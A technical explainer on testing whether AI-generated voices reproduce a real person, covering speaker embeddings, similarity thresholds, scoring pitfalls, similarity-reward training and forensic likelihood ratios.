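# Measuring when AI output reproduces a specific real person

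## Deciding which claim is being tested

Speech-synthesis software, which turns text into spoken audio, can now imitate a particular person's voice. Older systems offered a fixed list of speakers. Cai, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Hearing the Whispers* (2026) that today's models can produce a voice clone from a short recording of someone talking, without any further training on the speaker. Image generators can likewise produce a real person's face. A generated voice or face may also resemble someone nobody asked for, either because the model learned that person's likeness from its training data or by chance.

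People have complained that AI output reproduces them, as with OpenAI's Sky voice and a host voice in Google's NotebookLM. This complaint can mean at least four things, and good evidence for one may be useless for another.

### Four claims and four cases

In this section, the reference speaker is the real person, and reference recordings are recordings of that person. Saying that an output reproduces the reference speaker can mean that it is close to the reference recordings on some numerical scale. It can also mean that listeners believe they are hearing that person. The usual measure of this second claim is perceived sameness, the share of listeners who judge that two recordings come from the same speaker.

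The claim may be about the model's training. Identity memorization means that a model can produce a person's voice or face because it learned that person from training data. The claim may instead be legal, which raises the question of identifiability, or whether people would recognize a particular individual in the output. An identifiable person can still lose the case, because the outcome also depends on consent, purpose and jurisdiction.

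Four invented cases pull these claims apart.

- Someone feeds a ten-second voicemail from a neighbour into a speech model. The training data contained no recording of her. The clone is good enough to worry her family.
- A company hires an actor to record a synthetic voice. The actor's ordinary speaking voice happens to resemble a film star's, and the model has never processed a second of the star's speech.
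- A developer trains a model on forty hours of audiobooks by a little-known narrator. One of the stock voices in the finished product is hers in everything but name.
- A comedy app imitates a politician. The voice itself is wrong, but the drawl and the pauses are his, grossly exaggerated, and everyone knows at once who it is supposed to be. The developer tuned it by hand and used no recordings of him.

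| Case | Close to the recordings? | Do listeners take it for the person? | Learned from training data? | Identifiable in law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour, cloned from ten seconds | Yes | Usually | No | Probably, to those who know her |
| Film star, resembled by a hired actor | Perhaps | Many do | No, the model learned the actor | Disputed |
| Little-known narrator, memorized | Yes | Yes in a side-by-side test, but hardly anyone could name her | Yes | Doubtful |
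| Politician, crudely imitated | No | Everyone names him, few are fooled | No | Probably |

The legal column is the least certain. In Japan, for instance, the right to control the commercial use of one's persona rests only on case law, and Kato (2026), in *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution*, notes that no court there has tested it on a voice. Kato also describes a harder version of the hired-actor case, in which a company licenses and clones one actor with consent, then faces a claim from a second actor whom the clone happens to resemble.

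The other columns can also give different results in real data. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) played pairs of recordings to 1,290 listeners and asked whether each pair came from one speaker. When one recording was genuine and the other was a commercial system's clone of the same speaker, 41% of responses were "different people". When both recordings were genuine and came from the same speaker on different occasions, about 31% of responses were still "different people". Listeners are not very good at recognizing an unfamiliar speaker across two recordings, so the 41% is not the rate at which cloning failed. Cloning added about ten percentage points to the rate for genuine pairs.

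This report is mainly about voice, but memorization is easiest to see in faces, which researchers know more about. In *NAMESAKES*, Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) prompted four image models with the names of 1,269 public figures and compared the generated faces with real photographs. The models produced the actual person for some names, but made up a plausible stranger for names they had not learned, such as the invented "Jolie Fuster". Fame, measured by Wikipedia page views, correlated only moderately with likeness (between 0.36 and 0.53, depending on the model). Most of the variation was left unexplained, so fame alone can't show whether a model has memorized someone's face.

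Some speech models can copy anyone's voice from a short prompt, including people they never trained on, so a close match to the prompt doesn't show whether the speaker was in the training data. Cai and colleagues therefore had to build a separate test, which looks for signs that a model reproduces speakers it was trained on more faithfully than it reproduces other speakers.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

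Of the four claims, closeness to the recordings has the most developed methods, some of which are reused in the other tests. An examiner passes a reference recording and the disputed output through the same neural network. The network reduces each to a list of numbers, typically a few hundred, called a speaker embedding, which represents who is speaking. Researchers normally train such networks on recordings labelled by speaker, so that embeddings are more similar for recordings of the same person than for recordings of different people.

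Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. For embeddings *a* and *b*, one multiplies them number by number, adds up the products, and divides by the product of their lengths:

cosine similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

Cosine similarity ranges from −1 to 1. Suppose each embedding had only two numbers. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products of the matching numbers add up to 24 and each vector has length 5, so the similarity is 24/(5 × 5), or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), the products cancel, so the similarity is 0.

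The pairs of acted voices in a listening study by Hayashi and colleagues, which Kato describes, had similarity scores of about 0.47 when one person had spoken both and about 0.18 when two people had. A score of 0.47 is therefore typical of a same-speaker pair for that material and that network, and does not mean a 47% chance that the speaker is the same. Another network may produce scores in a different range, which is why Carbonneau, van Niekerk and colleagues (2025) warn in *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis* that a raw similarity score means little until it is compared with the scores of genuine recordings of the same speaker.

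To turn a score into a decision, someone has to choose a threshold at or above which scores count as a match. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the American standard for online authentication, name the two resulting error rates. The false match rate is the share of different-speaker pairs that the test accepts, and the false non-match rate is the share of same-speaker pairs that it rejects.

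A small invented set of scores shows how they move. Ten pairs really do share a speaker:

0.81, 0.76, 0.72, 0.68, 0.64, 0.61, 0.57, 0.52, 0.44, 0.41

Ten pairs do not:

0.59, 0.54, 0.47, 0.36, 0.29, 0.24, 0.18, 0.13, 0.08, 0.02

| Threshold | Wrongly accepted | False match rate | Wrongly rejected | False non-match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.59, 0.54, 0.47 | 30% | none | 0% |
| 0.50 | 0.59, 0.54 | 20% | 0.44, 0.41 | 20% |
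| 0.60 | none | 0% | 0.57, 0.52, 0.44, 0.41 | 40% |

The two lists overlap, so no threshold gets every pair right. At 0.50 the two error rates are both 20%, which is the system's equal error rate (EER). Researchers like the EER because it sums up a system in one number without requiring them to pick a threshold. But the threshold that produces it isn't necessarily the right one to use, and the choice can change the result. A disputed voice that scores 0.55 against its reference speaker matches at 0.50 but not at 0.60.

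Which error is worse depends on the use. NIST's *A Tale of Two Errors* contrasts a phone that fails to recognize its owner, who can type a password instead, with a police search that wrongly matches an innocent person to a stranger's fingerprints. For authentication, the NIST guidelines require a false match rate of one in 10,000 or better, recommend a false non-match rate below 5%, and forbid voice comparison. In a dispute over a generated voice, where neither party can simply try again, a false match means a developer is wrongly accused of copying someone, while a false non-match means the test gives no support to a person whose voice was cloned.

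Kato measured this trade-off on a collection of 1,168 Japanese voice actors. With the threshold at the EER for real recordings, a widely used English-trained network matched 68.2% of one system's clones to the actor they imitated and 19.0% to the wrong actor. A stricter threshold, set for a false match rate of about 1% on real recordings, cut wrong matches to 0.3% but also cut correct ones to 14.2%. At the same false match rate, a network trained on Japanese voice actors matched 57.1% correctly and practically none to the wrong person, so the choice of network can matter more than the choice of threshold.

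Published EERs look much more reassuring than this. In *The Voiceprint Fallacy*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite EERs of 0.87% and 0.39% for two systems on a standard benchmark of celebrity interviews. They caution against applying such figures to a particular case with different speakers and recording conditions, and Kato's clones support that caution.

### How similar, and how unusual

All of these error rates concern whether two voices belong to the same speaker. People who complain about a generated voice are often asking how much it sounds like them. If a film star complains that a hired actor's voice sounds like the star's, the complaint isn't settled by the fact that everyone agrees they are two different people.

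A system can be excellent at deciding whether two recordings are of the same speaker and poor at judging how alike two speakers sound. It is marked correct whenever it places two different speakers below the threshold, however alike they sound. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry*, trained networks under 35 conditions and compared each with listeners' ratings of how alike two different speakers sounded. The correlation between a network's equal error rate (EER) and its agreement with listeners was close to zero, at +0.07. In one comparison, a change in the training objective left the EER at 1.47% but raised the agreement with listeners from 0.11 to 0.41.

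Part of the problem is that embeddings leave out some features of speech. When Carbonneau and colleagues tried to recover various features from several common embeddings, they recovered pitch and voice quality well, but mostly could not recover speaking rate, the length of sounds or variation in pitch. Embeddings are therefore poorly suited to detecting the comedy app's imitation, since they represent its drawl and pauses worst. Human mimics also do badly against such systems. In an experiment that Sholokhov, Kinnunen and colleagues describe in *Voice Biometrics Security* (2019), mimicked speech scored far below the range of genuine speakers.

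Listeners also separate likeness from identity. *The Curious Case of Impersonators and Singers* (Stevenage, Singh and Dixey, 2023) describes an earlier study by López and colleagues in which five professional impersonators imitated three targets, sometimes from memory and sometimes just after hearing the target. Listeners rated the imitations made just after hearing the target as more similar, but they more readily judged the imitations from memory, which the researchers called caricatures, to be the target. In a much smaller test, reported in *Perceptual Auditory Aftereffects on Voice Identity Using Brief Vowel Stimuli*, five trained listeners assigned caricatured vowels to the right speaker 94% of the time and the original vowels 86% of the time. That test used too few listeners and vowels to prove much, but both results suggest that listeners can rank the same two voices in opposite orders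 depending on whether they are asked how similar each voice is to the target or whether it is the target.

A shared feature supports a common source only to the extent that it is unusual in the relevant population, meaning the people who could plausibly have been the source. If an output and a reference speaker share a low pitch and a regional accent, but so do half the men in the region, even a strong resemblance on both features hardly narrows down the source. Yang and colleagues describe this in terms of similarity, which is how closely the output matches the speaker, and typicality, which is how common the shared features are in the relevant population. Forensic examiners combine the two in a likelihood ratio.

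A test that rarely matches any one stranger by mistake can still be very likely to match at least one of many. Suppose it wrongly matches one stranger in a thousand, and treat strangers as independent. The chance that at least one of *N* strangers matches a given voice is then 1 − 0.999^*N*, which is 63% for a thousand strangers and over 99.9% for ten thousand. Sholokhov and colleagues built a more careful model from the scores of two systems, both now old, and estimated the chance of accepting the closest of many strangers as a given speaker. With 100,000 strangers, it reached as much as 98%. This matters in disputes because, of everyone who heard the voice, the people most likely to complain are those it most resembles.

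Singh and Raj take the opposing view in *Human Voice is Unique* (2025). They calculate the chance that any two people among ten billion share a voice, if 44 features describe a voice and each takes one of a few levels. The chance is about one in ten million with four levels per feature and about 5% with three; a match becomes certain only with two. But the calculation assumes that people are spread evenly over all possible combinations and that an ideal instrument records their voices. Real voices cluster, and the test in a real dispute uses one particular network on a few seconds of audio.

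Kato had a speech model invent 60 voices from written descriptions, without a reference recording or target speaker, and used two networks to compare them with about 1,100 real actors. The network trained on English matched 16.7% of the invented voices to an actor, and the one trained on Japanese matched 11.7%. The sample is small, and some of the matches could be actors the speech model memorized, since its developer has not disclosed the training data. Kato thinks coincidence is more likely because the two networks never flagged the same voice. On the English-trained network, the typical match between an invented voice and an actor scored higher than the median pair of genuine recordings of the same speaker.

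## Scoring a voice with speaker-verification embeddings

### The procedure

The score between one clip of a generated voice and one clip of the reference speaker depends heavily on the choice of clips, so a usable test compares many outputs with many recordings. Kunešová, Hanzlíček and Matoušek (2025), in *An Exploration of ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector Speaker Representations*, did this to find out which of three Czech voice-cloning systems best imitated 24 people from the radio, including politicians, actors and presenters. For each person and system, they synthesized 21 sentences and compared each one with 15 genuine recordings of that person, between 3 and 30 seconds long, so each average covers 315 comparisons.

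They took each person's recordings from as short a period as they could, ideally a single broadcast, so that the voice would not change between them. This is sensible for ranking systems, but in a dispute it would bias the test against finding a match. Recordings from one broadcast share a microphone, a room and a mood, so they resemble each other more than the person's recordings usually do, and any generated voice looks like a poor match by comparison. An examiner should collect reference recordings from several sessions, all from around the period of the alleged copying.

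The recordings should also match the output in language, speaking style and sound quality. If the complaint is that a cheerful voice assistant copies an actor, the actor's interviews make better references than her whispered scenes in a thriller. *Diagnose, Then Refine* (2026) scored emotional synthetic speech twice, once against a neutral recording of the speaker and once against five recordings in which the speaker expressed the same emotion. Of the systems compared, CosyVoice2, an open speech model, scored highest against the neutral recording and lowest against the emotional ones.

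The next step is to generate the speech to be scored. Speech models usually involve some randomness, so the same sentence comes out differently each time. An examiner who keeps only the closest imitation is measuring the model's best performance rather than its usual one. Carbonneau and colleagues recommend having the system speak the same sentences as the reference recordings, provided it did not train on them.

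The examiner then passes every recording through the network and averages the cosine similarity over all pairs. With *M* outputs, whose embeddings are *u*₁ to *u*_M, and *K* reference recordings, whose embeddings are *s*₁ to *s*_K:

score = (1 / (*M* × *K*)) × Σₘ Σₖ cos(*u*ₘ, *s*ₖ)

Some researchers report cosine distance, which is one minus the similarity. Here is an invented example with two outputs, two reference recordings and embeddings of only two numbers:

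| | Reference 1: (1, 0) | Reference 2: (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1: (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Output 2: (0.28, 0.96) | 0.28 | 0.80 |

The four similarities average 0.66. The examiner could instead average the embeddings first, which gives (0.44, 0.88) for the outputs and (0.9, 0.3) for the references, and then compute a single cosine similarity. This gives a higher score, 0.71, because averaging cancels some of the variation between clips. Either method works, as long as every score in the comparison uses the same one.

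A score of 0.66 can't be interpreted without a comparison. The two reference recordings score 0.80 with each other, so these outputs are further from the speaker's recordings than those recordings are from each other. Kunešová and colleagues set aside one genuine recording of each person and used it to compute three baselines: its average distance to the same person's other recordings, to those of the most similar other person among the 24, and to those of everyone else. A generated voice that is closer to the reference speaker than the most similar other person is at least unusual, but 23 other people are very few, and working out how strong the evidence is takes further analysis.

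### How the networks learn to tell people apart

Several families of network are in common use. The x-vector, one of the older designs, analyses short stretches of sound and pools the results over the whole recording, turning a clip of any length into a list of numbers, typically 512. ECAPA-TDNN has the same basic structure but adds shortcuts between layers and a mechanism that gives some moments of the recording more weight than others, and its embeddings usually have 192 numbers. Nvidia's TitaNet uses a different kind of convolution (the operation that scans the audio for patterns) but pools in a similar way. WavLM-based networks add a smaller speaker network, often an ECAPA-TDNN, to a large Microsoft model that learned general patterns of speech from unlabelled audio.

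Training also matters, particularly the loss, which is the measure of error that training reduces. With a classification loss, the network learns to identify the speaker from a fixed list. Chen and colleagues used a list of 5,994 people. The network keeps one vector per person, and each recording's embedding has to be closer to the right person's vector than to anyone else's. The popular variants AM-Softmax and AAM-Softmax require it to be closer by a margin. With AM-Softmax and a margin of 0.2, a cosine similarity of 0.70 to the right person counts as only 0.50, so training keeps separating the speakers' embeddings even after the network identifies the speakers correctly. After training, the engineers discard the list and keep the embeddings.

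A metric loss trains the network to compare recordings without using a list of speakers. The network receives a batch of recordings, for example two from each of 400 people, and learns to place each recording closer to the other one from the same person than to anyone else's. Metric losses include prototypical losses and GE2E, which the free package Resemblyzer uses.

These choices change the shape of the space in which the embeddings lie. Chen and colleagues measured how many directions each network spreads its speakers over. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the speakers' average embeddings along perpendicular directions, the effective number of directions is

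*d*_eff = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

The number of effective directions in an embedding space depends on how evenly the variance is spread. Four directions with equal variance count as 4, but if one of them has all the variance, the count is 1. An ECAPA-TDNN trained with AM-Softmax spread its speakers over about 98 effective directions. The same architecture, trained on the same people with a metric loss called Angular Prototypical, spread them over 33, with a similar equal error rate. Other things being equal, two strangers' embeddings are closer to perpendicular in a space with more effective directions, so they score nearer to zero. Two networks can therefore verify speakers about equally well but give quite different scores to the same pair of voices.

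A cutoff chosen for one network is therefore not valid for another. In *S2SCORE* (2026), an evaluation of speech translation across several languages, a WavLM-based network gave same-speaker pairs average similarities of 0.831 to 0.910 and different-speaker pairs 0.562 to 0.623. A cutoff of 0.5 would accept the typical different-speaker pair in that evaluation, but it would reject the typical same-speaker pair among the acted Japanese voices that Kato describes, which scored about 0.47.

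Similarity scores may not be comparable even when they come from networks with the same name. *GEPARD* (2026) gives the speech model Qwen3-TTS a WavLM similarity of 0.833 on the English part of a standard benchmark. *RSE-TTS* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.713 for a version of Qwen3-TTS on the same English benchmark, also with a WavLM-based network. The difference may come from the version of WavLM, the version of Qwen3-TTS or how the audio was processed. This gap of 0.12 is larger than most of the differences between systems that such papers report.

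The choice of network can also change how systems rank. *CaDiS* (2026) uses three networks to compare systems that convert one person's speech into another's voice in real time, and which system comes first depends on the network. When Kunešová and colleagues scored their clones with ECAPA-TDNN and TitaNet, one of the three cloning systems did clearly worse than the others. With x-vectors and Resemblyzer, the three scored nearly the same, and their order varied from speaker to speaker.

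### What the score misses and what distorts it

Carbonneau and colleagues examined seven networks, including x-vector, ECAPA-TDNN, GE2E and three based on WavLM. They measured features such as pitch and speaking rate from the audio, then trained a simple regression to predict each feature from the embedding alone. If the regression can't predict a feature for speakers outside its training data, the embedding probably contains little information about that feature.

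The embeddings captured average pitch and voice quality well but mostly missed rhythm. Voice quality here covers several measures of timbre, such as breathiness and the balance between high and low frequencies. A more flexible regression gave comparable results, so the rhythm information was probably missing rather than just hard to extract. The old x-vector retained more of it than newer networks that perform better at verification. This makes sense because a network that only has to tell people apart can discard whatever it doesn't need for that.

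The embeddings also encoded the length of the recording, which has nothing to do with identity. To measure how much such factors affect the results, Carbonneau and colleagues divided each speaker's recordings into two groups and treated one group as synthetic. They then tested how well a threshold on the similarity score could separate the groups. In this kind of test, synthesis researchers consider a higher equal error rate better, the reverse of speaker verification. A rate of 50% means that the network can't separate the groups at all, as would happen with a perfect clone, and 0% means that it separates them completely. Since both groups came from the same person, every result should have been about 50%.

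| Difference between the two groups | Equal error rate across the seven networks |
|---|---|
| None (random division) | 50–51% |
| Short recordings against long ones | 30–39% |
| Faint white noise (speech 40 decibels louder) | 42–48% |
| Moderate noise (speech 20 decibels louder) | 15–38% |
| Noise as loud as the speech | 1–10% |
| Treble raised | 43–48%, but 7% for GE2E |
| Treble lowered | 28–44%, but 1% for GE2E |
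| Treble raised, then corrected | 44–50% |
| Treble lowered, then corrected | 45–50% |

Noise as loud as the speech is an extreme case, but a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels is close to that of an ordinary home recording. The treble filters are more worrying, because they don't change who listeners think is speaking. GE2E scored a person's voice as somebody else's after a change of tone that anyone could make on a stereo.

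Recording quality can skew the score in favour of either party in a dispute. A noisy reference recording lowers the score and may hide real copying. Two recordings with the same hiss and muffled sound may score higher than they should, even if they come from different people.

Carbonneau and colleagues suggest three precautions. Having the system speak the same texts keeps the lengths similar. Measuring the noise in both the genuine and the synthetic speech shows whether the comparison is fair. Differences in tone can be corrected with an equalizer. For each frequency *f*, one divides the average power of the genuine recordings, *S*_rr(*f*), by that of the synthetic ones, *S*_xx(*f*), and sets the equalizer's gain *G* so that

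|*G*(*f*)|² = *S*_rr(*f*) / *S*_xx(*f*)

As the last two rows of the table show, this brought nearly all the networks back to about 50%.

Even with these precautions, the embeddings don't capture rhythm. U3D (Unit Duration Distribution Distance) is a separate measure proposed for that purpose.

1. A speech model called HuBERT, which learned from unlabelled audio, divides speech into small sound units. A clustering method gathers these into groups that roughly correspond to types of sound, such as vowels, fricatives (like *s* and *f*) and silence. Nobody has to transcribe the recordings, so the method is not tied to one language.
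2. The software cuts every recording into segments belonging to these groups and notes how long each segment lasts. This gives a distribution of durations per group, for the synthetic speech and for the genuine speech.
3. For each group, it computes the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. This is the average amount by which one would have to lengthen or shorten the segments to turn one distribution into the other. The distances can stand separately or be averaged.

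U3D gave an average distance of 2.15 between two halves of the same person's recordings, 18.40 between each person and the person with the most similar speaking rate, and 21.53 between random pairs. It therefore distinguishes people who speak at similar rates.

Most of that average comes from silence. For people with similar speaking rates, the distance was 71.9 for silences and between 4.2 and 12.0 for the other groups. Pauses depend on punctuation and editing as well as on the speaker, and a developer can trim them. Without silence, the averages are 1.4 for the same person and 7.7 for people with similar rates, so the measure still works, but an examiner should report the groups separately. Carbonneau and colleagues tested U3D on people reading prepared sentences, so it remains to be seen how well it works on conversation, or on an imitation like the politician's exaggerated drawl, where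 a measure of rhythm would be most useful.

### When synthetic speech outscores the speaker

Speech-synthesis papers usually call the similarity score SIM. They report it with the word error rate, the share of words that speech-recognition software gets wrong when transcribing the output. According to *Selective Classifier-free Guidance for Zero-shot Text-to-speech* (2025), SIM measures how well a system follows the recording it has to imitate, while the word error rate measures how well it follows the text.

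The benchmark in many of these papers, Seed-TTS-Eval, supplies a short recording of a person, called the prompt, and a new sentence for the system to speak in that person's voice. SIM compares the result with the prompt. The benchmark also has a genuine recording of the same person speaking the new sentence, so researchers can compute what the real speaker would have scored. One might expect this to be a ceiling. Xiang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS*, collected results from many systems, and a good number of them score higher than the real speaker:

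| Speech compared with the prompt | Chinese, WavLM | English, WavLM | Chinese, ERes2Net | English, ERes2Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker's own other recording | 0.755 | 0.734 | 0.775 | 0.742 |
| LongCat-AudioDiT | 0.818 | 0.786 | 0.806 | 0.771 |
| Dots.TTS | 0.810 | 0.771 | 0.818 | 0.792 |
| CosyVoice3 | 0.781 | 0.720 | 0.837 | 0.789 |
| Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS | 0.792 | 0.762 | 0.847 | 0.815 |

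ERes2Net is another speaker-verification network. For CosyVoice3 in English, the choice of network decides whether the clone beats the person.

Genuine recordings scored lower after passing through a vocoder, the last stage of a speech synthesizer, which builds the final sound wave. Their scores fell to 0.720 in Chinese and 0.700 in English, so the synthetic voices' higher scores must come from something other than the vocoder.

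A cloned voice can score closer to the original recording than the person's own next sentence does, mainly because the clone is compared with the same recording it was made from. A person may be more tired for one sentence than for another, or sit further from the microphone, and these differences change the embedding. A cloning system can reproduce the original recording's room sound, hiss and mood along with the voice, which brings the clone's embedding closer to that of the original.

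Several results support this explanation. Many systems treat the prompt as the beginning of their own output and continue from it, and Ma and colleagues point out that the prompt's wording and recording conditions then carry over along with the voice. Their own system otherwise works from a compressed summary of the prompt, and adding continuation raised its English score from 0.595 to 0.667. Summaries can also retain more than the voice. According to the *ZONOS2 Technical Report* (2026), another system's speaker embedding contained the length, words and pauses of the source clip.

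The evidence from noisy prompts is more mixed. Xiang and colleagues tested a commercial system from MiniMax with and without its noise-removal setting. Noise removal made the output cleaner according to an automatic quality measure, but lowered the ERes2Net similarity from 0.667 to 0.638 for noisy prompts and from 0.616 to 0.565 for echoing ones. These drops are consistent with part of the score coming from copied noise and echo, although noise removal can also damage the voice. For ElevenLabs' system, noise removal raised the similarity on echoing prompts from 0.415 to 0.444. Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS produced clean speech and still had some of the highest similarities, so a system can score high without copying the noise.

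A system can't raise its score just by copying a clip's background noise if its output is compared with a recording it never received. Ma and colleagues gave their system between 3 and 24 seconds of a person's speech and scored the output against a different recording of the same person. The average similarity score rose from 0.378 with 3 seconds to 0.569 with 24. Since the comparison recording stayed the same, the system must have picked up more about the speaker from the longer prompts.

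This also matters outside research. Someone who suspects that a stranger cloned her voice from a podcast will naturally offer that podcast as the reference recording. The resulting score exaggerates how well the clone reproduces her voice in general, although a very high score against the podcast and an ordinary score against her other recordings may help to identify the source.

### When developers train a system to raise the score

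Many developers now use the similarity score as a training signal. In the usual method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the system speaks the same sentence several times, a program scores each version, and training makes the versions with above-average scores more likely. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Beyond Fixed Targets* to adapt a speech model to one person from a single recording. The average similarity to the recording rose from 0.574 to 0.647, and the system made fewer word errors. Listeners' ratings of naturalness barely changed, from 3.83 to 3.87 out of 5, compared with 4.38 for real speech. The listeners did not rate likeness, so the study doesn't show whether the adapted voice sounded more like the person.

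When a system is trained to raise one network's similarity score, a simple check is to score the result with a network that took no part in the training. In *RAWD-TTS*, Maslov, Borodin and colleagues (2026) trained a Russian voice-cloning system with WavLM similarity as the only reward. The WavLM score rose from 0.733 to 0.763, and the score from ERes2Net, which was not used in training, rose just as much, from 0.704 to 0.734. The system had therefore learned more than the quirks of one network. Its word error rate also rose slightly, from 3.18% to 3.34%. But the two networks learned similar tasks and may share weaknesses. If both respond to the sound of the room, a system can raise both scores by copying that sound. Maslov and colleagues say that automatic scores cannot rule out this kind of exploitation.

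Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS may score well on ERes2Net because of how it was trained. Its developers included speaker similarity in the reward, using a method from *FlowTTS-GRPO* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), where ERes2Net supplied the similarity score. The finished system has the best ERes2Net scores in the table above in both languages, but LongCat-AudioDiT and Dots.TTS score higher on WavLM. The older CosyVoice3 also does relatively better on ERes2Net than on WavLM, so the reward may not fully explain the pattern.

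Wang and colleagues found that training a speech system on a single reward often made other qualities of its speech worse, so they rewarded similarity, intelligibility and sound quality together. In *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody* (2025), adding similarity to the reward raised the similarity score, but the system misspoke more often and sometimes failed to stop at the end of a sentence. *FlexiVoice* (2026) found that a similarity reward worked against emotional speech, because strong emotion makes a voice less similar to the reference recording. It replaced that reward with a yes-or-no judgement of whether the speaker was the same, which left more room for expression.

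Reinforcement learning can raise similarity scores above those of real speakers, but the extra points may mean little. On Seed-TTS-Eval, the system in the *VoxMel TTS Technical Report* (2026) scored 0.738 in English and 0.755 in Chinese before GRPO, almost exactly what the real speakers score in the table above. Afterwards it scored 0.753 and 0.776. *Tenlai-TTS 2.0* (2026) was already above the real speakers, and reinforcement learning raised its scores from 0.744 to 0.766 in English and from 0.782 to 0.811 in Chinese. It is hard to see how a generated voice could resemble a person more closely than the person's own recordings do. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that above a certain level, a higher similarity score makes little audible difference. Some developers limit the reward for similarity. In *Training a Compact, Strong, and Realistic Text-to-Speech Model* (2026),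 the reward stops growing at a similarity of 0.85, which is still well above what real speakers score if the network used for the reward has a scale like the benchmark's.

For a disputed voice, an examiner should ask which network the developer trained against and score the voice with a different one. A developer could presumably also train a voice to score low against a particular person while it still sounds like her, so a low score from a network the developer had access to is weak evidence of innocence.

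### A checklist of failures

*Data Augmentation for L2 English Speaking Assessment using TTS* (2026) traces its few bad clones to one recording, in which a long stretch of background noise before the person began to speak had spoiled the speaker embedding. The same recording would spoil a similarity test. Average similarity scores can also omit failed outputs. Ma and colleagues, for instance, exclude empty outputs from the similarity score and count them as word errors instead, which is reasonable only if the reader knows how many there were.

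| Failure | How it shows in the data |
|---|---|
| All reference recordings come from one session | They score very high with each other, and the average drops when a recording from another day joins them |
| One reference recording is spoiled by noise or long silence | It scores low with everything, including the speaker's other recordings |
| Noise or tone differs between outputs and references | Scores change markedly after equalization or after adding matching noise |
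| Recordings differ in length | Scores shift when the examiner trims all clips to the same length |
| Speaking styles differ | Outputs score low against neutral speech and recover against speech with the same emotion |
| The reference is the recording that the system copied | The score drops against the speaker's other recordings |
| The prompt is still attached to the output | The opening seconds score close to 1 and the rest much lower |
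| Someone removed failed or unconvincing outputs | There are fewer scores than generated clips, or a fresh batch scores lower |
| The cutoff comes from another network or kind of recording | Known strangers pass in large numbers, or known same-speaker pairs fail |
| The developer trained against the scoring network | The voice scores high with that network and unremarkably with others |
| The likeness lies in rhythm or mannerism | People recognize the person despite a low score, and the durations of sounds match closely |

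## Turning a similarity score into evidence

### Similarity weighed against typicality

Suppose a developer admits that it built a synthetic voice from one woman's recordings but won't say whose. A speaker believes the recordings were hers, and an examiner who compares the synthetic voice with her recordings gets a similarity score of 0.55. The score's value as evidence depends on how often such scores occur when two samples share a source and how often they occur when the samples don't.

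Say that 4% of same-source pairs score within a narrow band around 0.55, and that 0.2% of different-source pairs do. The likelihood ratio is the first share divided by the second, which is 20. If *E* is the evidence, *H*ₛ the explanation that the samples share a source and *H*_d the explanation that they don't, then

likelihood ratio = *p*(*E* | *H*ₛ) / *p*(*E* | *H*_d)

*Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison* (Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues, 2021), a statement by researchers and practitioners from several countries, describes the top of the fraction as a measure of similarity and the bottom as a measure of typicality. A ratio above 1 supports a common source, a ratio below 1 supports different sources, and a ratio of exactly 1 supports neither.

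It is easy to misread a ratio of 20 as a 95% chance that the voice is hers. That would be right only if the two explanations were equally probable before anyone analysed the voice. Suppose instead that 600 women could have supplied the recordings and that nothing else singles any of them out. The prior probability for the reference speaker is then 1 in 600, or odds of 1 to 599. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio:

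posterior odds = (1/599) × 20 = 20/599

This is a probability of 20/619, or about 3%. Counting people gives the same answer. About 1.2 of the other 599 women would score in the band by coincidence, and the true source has a 4% chance of scoring there, so the probability is 0.04/(0.04 + 1.2), or about 3%.

The score has made the reference speaker about 19 times more likely to be the source, but she still probably isn't. Other evidence could change that. If the developer's training folder contains a file with her name on it, and such a file is 100 times more probable if she is the source than if she isn't, the odds rise to 2,000/599 and the probability to 77%. Morrison and colleagues therefore warn against dismissing a likelihood ratio just because it is close to 1. Ratios can only be multiplied like this if the pieces of evidence are independent and concern the same two explanations.

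Words can make a ratio of this size sound much stronger than it is. On the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) verbal scale, "strong support" corresponds to ratios between 10,000 and 1,000,000. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?*, a study of face comparison, reports that most examiners chose "strong support" for a pair of photographs with a calculated ratio of about 27.

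### Estimating the ratio

To estimate a likelihood ratio, an examiner collects recordings from people in the relevant population, under conditions like those of the case. The software scores many same-speaker and different-speaker pairs, which gives two distributions, and the examiner compares their heights at the disputed score. With few recordings the heights are unreliable in the tails, so examiners usually fit a smooth curve. The common choice is logistic regression, which makes the logarithm of the ratio a straight-line function of the score. If the fitted line were

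log₁₀(likelihood ratio) = −4.2 + 10 × score

then a score of 0.42 would be neutral, 0.55 would give a ratio of about 20, and 0.60 would give about 63.

This conversion is called calibration. In a well-calibrated system, ratios of about 20 turn up 20 times as often among same-speaker pairs as among different-speaker pairs. Poor calibration can make all the ratios too high or too low, or place them too far from 1 or too close to it.

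A cosine similarity is a weak starting point for calibration because it measures only similarity. Suppose one disputed voice is so ordinary that it scores 0.5 against half the population, and another is so unusual that it scores near zero against almost everyone. If each scores 0.55 against its own reference speaker, the line above gives both a ratio of 20, even though the match is much stronger evidence for the unusual voice. Morrison (2016), in *Calculation of forensic likelihood ratios*, simulated a population whose true ratios were known and found scores based on similarity alone inadequate. Under the 2021 consensus, a score should also reflect how typical the voice is before it is calibrated. An established way to do this is probabilistic linear discriminant analysis (PLDA), which models how embeddings vary within one speaker and between speakers.

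The usual measure of the resulting ratios is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr. With *N*ₛ same-speaker pairs and *N*_d different-speaker pairs,

Cllr = ½ × [ (1/*N*ₛ) Σ log₂(1 + 1/LR) + (1/*N*_d) Σ log₂(1 + LR) ]

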